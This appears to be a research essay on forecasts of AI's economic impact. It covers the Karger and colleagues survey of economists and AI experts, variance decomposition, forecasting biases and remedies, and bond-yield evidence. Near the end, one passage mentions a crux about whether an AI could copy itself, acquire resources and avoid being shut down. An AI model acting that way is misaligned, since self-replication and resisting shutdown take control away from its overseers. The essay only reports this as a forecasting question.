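Most of the evidence for these biases comes from forecasts of other things, such as house prices and court awards. The most detailed evidence about AI and growth is the survey by Karger and colleagues, who asked economists, people who work on AI and several other groups for forecasts under the same three scenarios of AI progress. The scenarios help show whether someone forecasts high growth because they expect AI to become very capable or because they expect capable AI to do a lot for the economy.

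### Who took part

Karger and colleagues ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. After removing people who did not fit their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. In most results, they combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts".

The researchers looked for economists in publications, at conferences and in the 100 top-ranked institutions. They also invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics and many other famous economists, but only 2 of the 69 economists who took part came from this group. Of the rest, 43 studied growth and technology and 24 studied AI. The 69 were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. The company employees came from developers of leading AI models and from heavily funded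 start-ups, and the policy researchers came from American think tanks and similar organisations.

Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, and superforecasters earned $60 an hour. Members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. There were also prizes for the best written explanations, but no reward for accuracy.

### The scenarios and the forecasts

Each scenario describes what AI can do by 2030. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Participants could still assume that firms would be slow to use AI.

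| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all that take five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
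| Probability: economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Probability: AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Probability: superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Probability: public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Participants forecast average yearly growth in US GDP for two five-year periods. They gave an overall forecast, based on everything they believed, and a separate forecast for each scenario. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, they also gave a figure they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below and another they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

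Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's answers were consistent. For example, someone who expects 2%, 3% and 4% growth in the three scenarios can't sensibly expect 5% overall. They asked people with inconsistent answers to revise them, and removed some of the forecasts that people left unchanged. These checks made little difference to the results.

The medians were:

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2045–2049 | Low and high figures for rapid, 2045–2049 |
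|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, even in the scenario where AI progress is rapid. The groups hardly differ in their overall forecasts for the first period, and differ most about the late 2040s in the rapid scenario.

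The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, yet expected growth of only 2.5%, about the same as in the previous five years. This may look inconsistent, but it isn't. For 2025–2029, their medians were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5

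Karger and colleagues summarise the written explanations economists gave for expecting so little extra growth from such capable AI. Economists often mentioned how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of chips and power, or thought that trade wars and an ageing population would cancel out part of the gain. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

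Some economists also thought that rapid progress could lead to war, social collapse or human extinction, any of which would reduce growth.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Cunningham (2025) argues in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasts, including those by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, assume AI will not improve. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, economists and AI enthusiasts who agreed on what AI could do would forecast similar growth.

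To test this, they used a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of forecasts into parts with different causes. Suppose the only forecasters are Ann and Ben. Ann gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Both expect 2% growth if progress is not rapid. If it is rapid, Ann expects 6% growth, but Ben still expects 2% because he thinks even very capable AI would not affect growth. In either scenario, both accept that growth could differ from their forecast, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

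If we picked one of them at random and drew an outcome from that person's beliefs, the variance of the outcomes would be 3.04. It has four parts:

1. **Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario.** The standard deviation is 1, which contributes 1² = 1.
2. **Disagreement about growth within a scenario.** They disagree only about the rapid scenario. Ann thinks it is three times as likely as Ben does, so her forecast for it gets three times the weight, and the average is 5%. She is 1 point from this average and Ben is 3 points from it, which gives a variance of (3 × 1² + 3²) ÷ 4 = 3. The rapid scenario has an average probability of 20%, so this part contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.
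3. **Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.** Average growth is 3 points higher in the rapid scenario (5% instead of 2%). Someone who gives that scenario a probability of p contributes p × (1 − p) × 3². That is 1.89 for Ann and 0.81 for Ben, an average of 1.35.
4. **Disagreement about which scenario will happen.** Ann's 30% and Ben's 10% are both 10 points from their average of 20%, which contributes 0.1² × 3² = 0.09.

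The second and fourth parts show what Ann and Ben disagree about. They disagree far more about the economy (0.6) than about AI (0.09). The economists' forecasts had the same pattern:

| Source of variance | Ann and Ben | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 33% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 20% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
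| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 44% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what will happen. Economists disagree with one another mainly about how AI would affect the economy. For growth in 2025–2029, that disagreement has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 for disagreement about AI progress. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern for unemployment, household income and the share of adults in the labour force.

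Disagreement about AI contributes so little to disagreement about growth partly because these economists don't think AI matters much for growth. The figures imply that they expect, on average, only about 1 percentage point more growth in the rapid scenario than in the others. Even if half of them were certain of rapid progress and half were certain it would not happen, the resulting disagreement about growth would have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. If they expected rapid progress to add 20 points to growth, the same disagreement about AI would matter far more.

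The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. If one economist is sure progress will be slow and another is sure it will be moderate, the calculation counts part of their disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. This error is probably small. Economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 points, so correcting it would move roughly 2 of the 16 percentage points in the second row to the fourth.

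Two people can imagine different things when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues found that participants who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed that AI would be better at mental work, and robots less capable, than described. The researchers think this had a limited effect on the result because the explanations were broadly similar.

### Where Cunningham may still be right

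Cunningham was writing about published forecasts, which are often based on very different assumptions about AI. Korinek and Suh assume that machines automate all work within twenty years, while Acemoglu uses savings measured with existing tools. Either could accept the other's arithmetic but reject the assumptions. Cunningham's collection also includes an IMF study of Europe that uses almost the same three inputs as Acemoglu's, so the lower forecasts are less independent than they look.

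A forecast can assume that AI will improve and still predict little extra growth. The Penn Wharton forecast assumes that savings in labour costs will grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades, yet it adds only 0.15 percentage points to annual growth up to 2035. It also assumes that firms will eventually automate only 23% of exposed tasks, the same share Acemoglu used. Whether that share should rise as AI improves depends partly on AI and partly on the economy, so disagreements about the two are hard to separate completely.

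The rapid scenario tests Cunningham's claim more directly. Even when asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, about a fifth of Korinek and Suh's 18%. If the disagreement were only about AI, that assumption should have brought the two figures much closer.

A defender of Cunningham could reply that automating "most" tasks still leaves weak links that could hold growth back, and that the economists might have forecast far more growth under complete automation. Asking them about complete automation would help settle this. If their median forecast stayed near 4%, they would clearly be rejecting the economics of the explosive growth models, not only the models' assumptions about AI.

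### What the biases predict about the groups

If people generalise from their own jobs, company employees should forecast more growth than policy researchers, whose work is more like that of economists. The published growth tables combine these two groups, so they don't allow this comparison.

In written explanations of their GDP forecasts, economists most often cited AI-driven productivity, past growth, slow adoption, political and economic headwinds, extreme outcomes and an ageing workforce. The other groups mostly gave similar reasons. Personal experience of using AI at work was not among the main themes in any of the published summaries. But a programmer who generalises from her own job may not realise it, and might describe her reasoning as a forecast of AI-driven productivity.

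When explaining their productivity forecasts, company employees also mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists and policy researchers did. This would be surprising if they were only extrapolating from their own jobs or promoting their employers' products. Policy researchers were the most likely to mention a possible bubble in AI investment. But each group was so small that a few answers could have produced either difference.

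If people trust growth models because the models are simple, people who give high forecasts should mention those models in their explanations. Karger and colleagues looked at the participants whose overall growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth. Many expected AI to cause scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh everything holding growth back. Faster discovery also drives growth in the models, but participants could have got this idea from AI company leaders or their own research. Others thought the world might change so much that US GDP would no longer be a useful measure. So the explanations neither confirm nor rule out a preference for simple models.

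Motivated reasoning should matter most for distant and uncertain questions, and AI experts' forecasts fit this pattern. Their median growth forecast was the same as the economists' for 2025–2029, half a point higher for 2045–2049, and 1.8 points higher for the same later period if AI progress is rapid. But a selection effect could produce the same pattern.

The remaining explanation, that AI experts have better information about AI, fits less well. Such information should mainly affect how fast people expect AI to improve, but AI experts gave rapid progress an average probability of 16%, close to the economists' 14%. The groups differed more about how rapid progress would affect the economy, which economists are better placed to judge.

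AI experts and economists differed more in their high forecasts than in their low ones. For the rapid scenario in 2045–2049, the lowest quarter of AI experts expected growth of 3.1% or less, and the lowest quarter of economists expected 3.0% or less. The highest quarter of AI experts expected at least 10%, compared with at least 4.5% for economists. A bias that affected everyone who works on AI should have raised the low forecasts too. A bias could still affect company employees if most of the low forecasts came from policy researchers, which is another reason to want separate results for the two groups.

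The economists may be the unusual group. Superforecasters and members of the public have no obvious stake in the AI industry, yet both expected more growth in the rapid scenario than economists did. Economists might know more about what limits growth, or they might be too attached to its past rate, but the groups' answers can't show which.

Every group's overall forecast for 2025–2029 was within 0.1 points of recent growth. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. If this anchoring occurred, it affected AI experts as well, so comparing groups would not reveal it.

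Superforecasters relied on past growth in their explanations more than any other group did. In the rapid scenario, their forecast for 2045–2049 was still half a point higher than the economists', so starting from past growth did not stop them from moving away from it.

Another result resembles anchoring but can be explained without it. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%. If rapid progress adds about 1 percentage point to growth, making it 10 percentage points more likely should raise the forecast by only 0.1 points, which rounding or differences between the two samples could easily hide.

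The survey also allows a rough check on whether people's political preferences affect their forecasts. Someone who wants the government to guarantee jobs has a motive to believe that AI will destroy many of them. About 57% of the public supported a job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Yet in the rapid scenario, the public expected 57.7% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, more than the 55% that economists expected. Political preferences therefore don't explain the difference between these two groups, although they could still affect individuals' forecasts.

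### Limits of the survey

The 1.8-point gap between AI experts and economists is an imprecise estimate because only 47 AI experts answered the growth questions. The 95% confidence interval for their median in that scenario runs from 3.5% to 7.0%, and the economists' runs from 3.0% to 4.0%. The true gap could be small or as large as 4 points.

The 27 company employees may not resemble the people critics usually accuse of bias. Before removing duplicates, Karger and colleagues listed 1,755 people from heavily funded AI start-ups and similar companies but only 454 from the developers of leading models, so few participants may have worked at the laboratories whose leaders predict a boom. An engineer who earns much more than $100 an hour also had little reason to spend eight hours on a survey, and someone convinced that AI would soon transform the world might have had even less.

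Accuracy did not affect anyone's pay, and the prizes for explanations could have gone to persuasive arguments for wrong forecasts. Paying for accuracy would have been difficult, since nobody will know the growth rate for 2045–2049 until 2050. But without such payments, it is harder to distinguish sincere forecasts from careless or strategic ones.

Karger and colleagues also limited the influence of extreme forecasts by capping growth at 10% when they combined people's full ranges of expected outcomes. Growth of 30% counted the same as growth of 10%. The cap doesn't affect the medians in the table, but it hides the size of the forecasts that critics most often attribute to bias. Without it, measured disagreement about the economy would probably be larger. The average gap between scenarios would also grow, so disagreement about AI would contribute more too.

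The variance decomposition leaves out people whose forecasts were inconsistent with one another. For 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, no possible forecast for slow or moderate progress could reconcile their overall forecasts with their forecasts for rapid progress. The proportion was generally higher among the public, so the public's results are less reliable.

### How wording changes the answers

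The wording of a question can also change survey results. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked some of the 2,778 AI researchers it surveyed when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave even odds of this by 2047. The survey asked others about every *occupation* instead, and their combined forecast gave even odds only by 2116.

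If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, since a job such as an accountant's consists of tasks. The forecast date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. In the group's 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences in respondents' information, jobs or hopes can't explain the gap between their answers about tasks and about occupations. One possible explanation is that "every task" brings to mind a list of separate skills, whereas "every occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a teacher and everything that makes them hard to replace. AI researchers' answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability by a certain year than when they were asked for the year in which a certain probability would be reached.

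Everyone in the survey by Karger and colleagues read the same scenarios, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the differences between groups. But the wording could have raised or lowered all the forecasts together.

Question wording also affects growth models that take their inputs from surveys. Models like Korinek and Suh's need a date for full automation, and the same survey of AI researchers can justify either 2047 or 2116, depending on which question is used. A modeller who wanted an early or late boom could choose the date that produces it without misreporting what the researchers said.

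## Methods for reducing these biases, and whether they work

Researchers have tested several ways of making forecasts less biased. Most of the tests used questions that were resolved within about a year, so a method that worked in them may fail for forecasts of growth in 2050. The method also has to suit the bias. Arguing the opposite case may help someone who wants a boom, but a programmer won't learn from it how much of the economy works the way she does.

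### Weighting experience by sector and task

A forecaster who generalises from her own job can correct for this by doing a calculation like Acemoglu's separately for each kind of work. She multiplies each kind's share of the economy by her estimates of its exposure, adoption and savings, then adds up the results.

Suppose AI has halved the cost of a software engineer's work, and she forecasts that it will halve everyone's costs within ten years. Output would double, which adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth. Her recomputed forecast might look like this:

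| Kind of work | Share of economy | Tasks AI can help with | Share of those where firms use it | Cost saving | Gain for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Other office work | 35% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Health care | 18% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 42% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Total | 100% | | | | 4.8% |

The health care share comes from AI Frontiers, and the first two rows add up to the 40% of US GDP exposed to AI in the Penn Wharton model. The other figures are illustrative. A gain of 4.8% over ten years is about half a percentage point a year, one-fifteenth of her first forecast.

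Her experience now affects only the first row. If she thinks other office work will follow software, she can copy the first row's percentages into the second, which raises the total to 13.4%, or about 1.3 points a year. A colleague who disagrees can then dispute her assumption about office work specifically.

The method leaves out new products and faster research, so it can't rule out explosive growth. It also has a dozen percentages that a forecaster who wants a particular result could adjust. Nobody seems to have measured whether it makes growth forecasts more accurate.

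### Averaging models and showing what decides the answer

Forecasters who trust one elegant model too much can average its forecast with those of other models. In a 2001 review of 30 comparisons, J. Scott Armstrong found that averaging several forecasts, mostly short-range business and economic ones, reduced errors by about 12% compared with the typical single forecast. Averaging helps when models err in different directions, but it can't remove an error they share, such as assuming that AI will not improve.

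Averages can also mislead when models make very different predictions. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a model that predicts 2% growth and a 10% chance to one that predicts 25%, the average is 4.3%, a rate that neither model predicts. Readers learn more from the two forecasts and their probabilities.

Modellers should also show how the forecast changes with the parameter that matters most. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that parameter is Φ, the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas. With population growth of 1%, long-run growth is 4% if Φ is 0.8, 9% if it is 0.9 and 19% if it is 0.95. If these three values of Φ are equally likely, average growth is 10.7%, but a modeller who used the average Φ, 0.883, would report 7.6%. A single best guess for Φ therefore understates average growth and hides how much the forecast depends on a number nobody can measure precisely.

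### Arguing the opposite case

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two remedies for motivated reasoning. They gave students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty two studies, one with evidence that it deters murder and one with evidence that it does not. Students who received no special instructions rated the study they agreed with as better research, and their views became more extreme. Asking students to be as fair as a judge made no difference. But the bias disappeared among students who had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

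Forecasters can also ask whether they would judge evidence about AI the same way if it had shown the opposite result. For example, METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down. An enthusiast who dismisses the trial because it had only 16 participants should ask whether she would have dismissed it if AI had made them 19% faster. A sceptic who cites the trial should ask whether he would have cited it with that result.

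The finding fits the bargaining experiment by Babcock and colleagues, in which listing the weaknesses of one's own case nearly removed the bias but a warning about bias did not. A similar exercise may reduce anchoring. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. The price had much less influence on experts who were first asked to think of reasons it might be wrong. An economist who starts from 2% growth could list reasons the last century might be a poor guide to future growth.

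In these experiments, people weighed evidence more evenly or relied less on an irrelevant number, but this does not necessarily make their forecasts more accurate. An enthusiast and a sceptic could both weigh the evidence without bias and still share a mistaken assumption about how fast firms adopt technology.

### Forecasting training and rewards

The best evidence that training improves accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections, wars and treaties. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that forecasters who were trained in probability were more accurate, as were those who worked in teams. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) examined all four years and found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11%.

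The tournament used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is:

(p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Cutting a score of 0.20 by 10% gives 0.18, which is equivalent to raising the probability given to an event that happens from 55% to 58%. That gain is useful for an hour's work but tiny compared with the gap between forecasts of 0.07 and 18 points.

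The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, but people forecasting AI's effect on growth often disagree about which past events are similar. A sceptic may start from a century of 2% growth and an enthusiast from the accelerations that followed farming and the Industrial Revolution, and both would be following the training. They also could not learn from their mistakes as the volunteers did, because the volunteers found out within months whether they had been right.

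Rewards for accuracy seem to help most with answers that people don't fully believe. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans about politically charged facts, such as how unemployment had changed under a president. Small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Apparently, many people had been choosing answers that favored their party over ones they believed. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to standard tests of cognitive bias. The students spent about 40% longer on the questions but made nearly as many errors. Paying for accuracy may therefore discourage strategic forecasts without correcting a sincere belief that one's own job is typical.

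### Paying for forecasts of the distant future

The Brier score rewards honesty because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. This incentive is weak for distant events. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2050 but is tempted to announce 50% to attract attention. A sponsor promises to pay her $100 × (1 − her Brier score) in 2050. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.09 and earns $91 on average, while the exaggerated one has a score of 0.25 and earns $75. Exaggerating costs her $16 on average, but not for 24 years. If she discounts the future at 5% a year, that loss is worth about $5 today, which is less than the attention might bring her.

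A forecaster may also doubt that the sponsor will still exist. If her forecast is conditional on a scenario that never happens, it cannot be scored.

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits two groups of skilled forecasters who can't communicate and, once everyone has answered, pays each person according to how well they predicted the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to weigh the evidence carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same. In a 2021 test led by Ezra Karger, who later led the survey of growth forecasts, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as conventional scoring did on short-range questions. According to Hadshar, the 2022 forecasting tournament used it for long-range questions.

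However, it can't detect a bias that both groups share. Each group's forecast is the best forecast from the evidence, plus any shared bias, plus the group's own error, so the shared bias cancels out when the organiser compares the groups. Suppose the evidence justifies a 10% chance of explosive growth, but a shared bias leads both groups to say 3%. Everyone who says 3% receives full payment. A forecaster who notices the mistake still earns most by saying 3%, because she expects the others to say it.

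After the 2022 tournament, the organisers repeated its question about a year of world growth above 15%, this time without paying for accuracy. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecast barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%, while the experts' fell from 16.9% to 10%. This is weak evidence about the effect of payment, because many more people answered the second time and only ten of the experts in this comparison had answered the first time.

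### What bond yields imply about growth

Bond prices offer a test that doesn't depend on surveys, because investors in government bonds risk money on the future. The relevant figure is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Some governments sell bonds that compensate investors for inflation, and the yields (yearly returns) on these bonds measure the real rate fairly directly.

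People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Both push interest rates up. In the simplest version of the theory:

r = ρ + θ × g

r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, including the chance that they won't live to spend it. θ measures how strongly they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%.

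Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this rule to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The US 30-year real rate averaged only 0.7% in 2022, and in 2021 the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. Fear of extinction should also raise rates, they added, because people who expect extinction have less reason to save. They concluded that either advanced AI was decades away, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who bet on rising rates could profit greatly. They thought the unclaimed profit in the US government bond market alone could easily reach $1 trillion.

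Their rate of 31% assumes that investors are certain of the boom. Suppose instead that investors see some chance of 2% growth for 15 years followed by 30% growth for another 15, and otherwise expect 2% throughout. With the same preferences, the yield on a 30-year bond would be:

| Chance of the boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

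The yield rises slowly at first because an extra dollar is worth little to people who have become rich. Investors value a bond mainly for the futures in which the boom doesn't come, so those futures largely set its price. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider a boom near-certain, but poor evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance. Chow and colleagues likewise apply their argument most firmly to forecasts of advanced AI within ten years.

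### Current yields and the objections

Real yields have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. The US 10-year yield rose from about −1.1% in mid-2021 to 1.9% in April 2026, according to State Street, an asset manager. Costa (2026) reported in *Macro Update* that it had reached 2.4% by mid-July, its highest level in more than two years. Convex Trade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) put the 30-year yield at 2.73% in mid-May. Assuming the same preferences as before, that 30-year yield implies average growth of about 1.7% a year for thirty years.

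It is hard to tell how much of the rise is related to AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the US–Iran war. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* points to government borrowing, slowing growth and declining trust in economic policy. By contrast, Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks traders are becoming more confident about growth. Convex Trade's figures show the 30-year yield rising from 2.43% to 2.78% between 27 February and 27 March. This increase of 0.35 percentage points is as large as the effect shown in the table for a 10% chance of the boom.

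The link between growth and interest rates may be weak. In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2015), Hamilton, Harris and colleagues examined data going back to the 19th century and called the link "much more tenuous than widely believed". Chow and colleagues reply in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that most earlier studies had to guess expected inflation from past inflation. They report a clearer link when they use inflation-linked bonds, or professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries.

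Uncertainty pulls rates the other way, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule that includes it:

r = ρ + θ × g − θ² × variance of growth ÷ 2

If θ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5%, the safe interest rate should rise by 3 percentage points. New uncertainty with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points would cancel that increase, and forecasts for AI span a range that wide. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7% with substantial risk, and the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

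AI might also make some people richer and others poorer. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. People who own few shares may expect AI to reduce their wages and want safe savings, even as the economy booms. Chow and colleagues answered an earlier form of this objection. They argued that rich investors have more influence on prices, and that growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone.

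Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth consists partly of new products, people may have as much use for extra money as before. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy a cure for ageing in 2050 has a good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that the rule would fail in this case.

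### How yields move when AI companies release models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields change after news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If good news about AI raises growth expectations, the simple rule implies that yields should rise. Instead, long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

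They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was large and statistically significant only around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news.

Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with randomly chosen dates from the same years. Changes as extreme as those around the good-news releases occurred less than 1% of the time using a window of 15 trading days either side, and 4% of the time using 30. Another test, which allowed for companies timing releases in response to one another, gave weaker results of 3% and 12%. Removing any two or three release dates didn't alter the direction of the change but could make the result statistically insignificant.

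Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 points, enough to eliminate most of normal growth. Within the same model, each release could instead have made investors think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions restrictive.

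Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer an explanation in which investors become more optimistic. Faster growth brings in much more tax but raises government spending only a little, which makes US debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt, and could lower yields on ordinary (not inflation-linked) bonds by about 0.7 percentage points. If this were the main reason, the price of insurance against a US default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it.

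The type of model may matter too. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, citing Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). No explanation is clearly established, so economists can't be sure whether a growing belief in explosive growth would raise or lower bond yields. Today's yields therefore can't show that enthusiasts are biased.

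Investors may also share everyone else's biases. Someone who is right about growth in 2050 could bet against them and lose money for twenty years before the bet pays off, so she has less power to correct long-range errors than short-range ones.

### Debate between opponents

If bias causes forecasters to disagree, a structured debate might reduce the disagreement by making each side answer the other's best evidence. The teams in the 2022 tournament held such a debate. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their forecasts for the date of advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI specialists, though only nine specialists answered. Even after the debate, superforecasters thought a year of world growth above 15% was much less likely than the tournament's experts as a whole did.

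In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics took part for eight weeks. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

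The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. The best one was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Their forecasts were much closer over a thousand years, with the median sceptic giving a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the median worried participant 40%.

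Participants may have changed their views so little because they were stubborn, or because they had already heard the other side's arguments. Hearing the same arguments again would have given them no reason to change their minds.

Growth may be an easier subject for such a debate than extinction, because statisticians measure growth every quarter, while nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction. Economists' views are also closer together than those of the institute's participants, who were chosen because they disagreed strongly. But growth may be harder in other ways. The variance decomposition of economists' forecasts showed that they disagree mainly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, so cruxes about what AI can do, like the best one in 2023, would miss most of their disagreement.

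### Naming signs in advance

Forecasters can also turn a distant disagreement into several nearer ones by saying now what they expect to see in the next few years. AI Frontiers suggests data that could test each of the three disputed assumptions behind the range of growth forecasts:

| Disputed assumption | Sign favouring high growth | Sign favouring low growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI will master tasks with no clear measure of success | Wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain | Copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople stay as valuable |
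| Regulation and habit won't hold back its use for long | AI use accelerates in regulated sectors such as health care | AI use levels off in those sectors |
| AI can automate research | Discoveries increase with computing power instead of the number of researchers | Research productivity continues its long decline |

For research, AI Frontiers also suggests watching patents per dollar spent, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. In May 2026 it judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics on all three assumptions, but noted that people who predict explosive growth were not making claims about 2026.

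These signs have no dates or thresholds, so either side could explain away a disappointing result. Wages are especially ambiguous. Nurses' pay, for example, might rise because the population is ageing, whatever AI can do. Forecasters should therefore choose a threshold and a deadline, and state the probability that the threshold will be reached by then.

Suppose an enthusiast gives a 40% chance that AI will handle a certain share of routine appointments at US clinics by the end of 2029, and a sceptic gives a 5% chance. A listener who thinks the enthusiast's view of AI has a 10% chance of being right should raise that 10% to 47% if AI reaches that share, and lower it to about 7% if it doesn't. Training, conventional scoring and rewards can all help with a question like this, because the answer will be known in three years.

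The enthusiast might be right about AI in health care but still wrong about its effect on economic growth. Each side should therefore also publish two growth forecasts, one for if the sign appears and one for if it doesn't. If a sceptic would forecast 2% in both cases, the evidence from clinics has no bearing on his view, and he needs to name something else that would change it.
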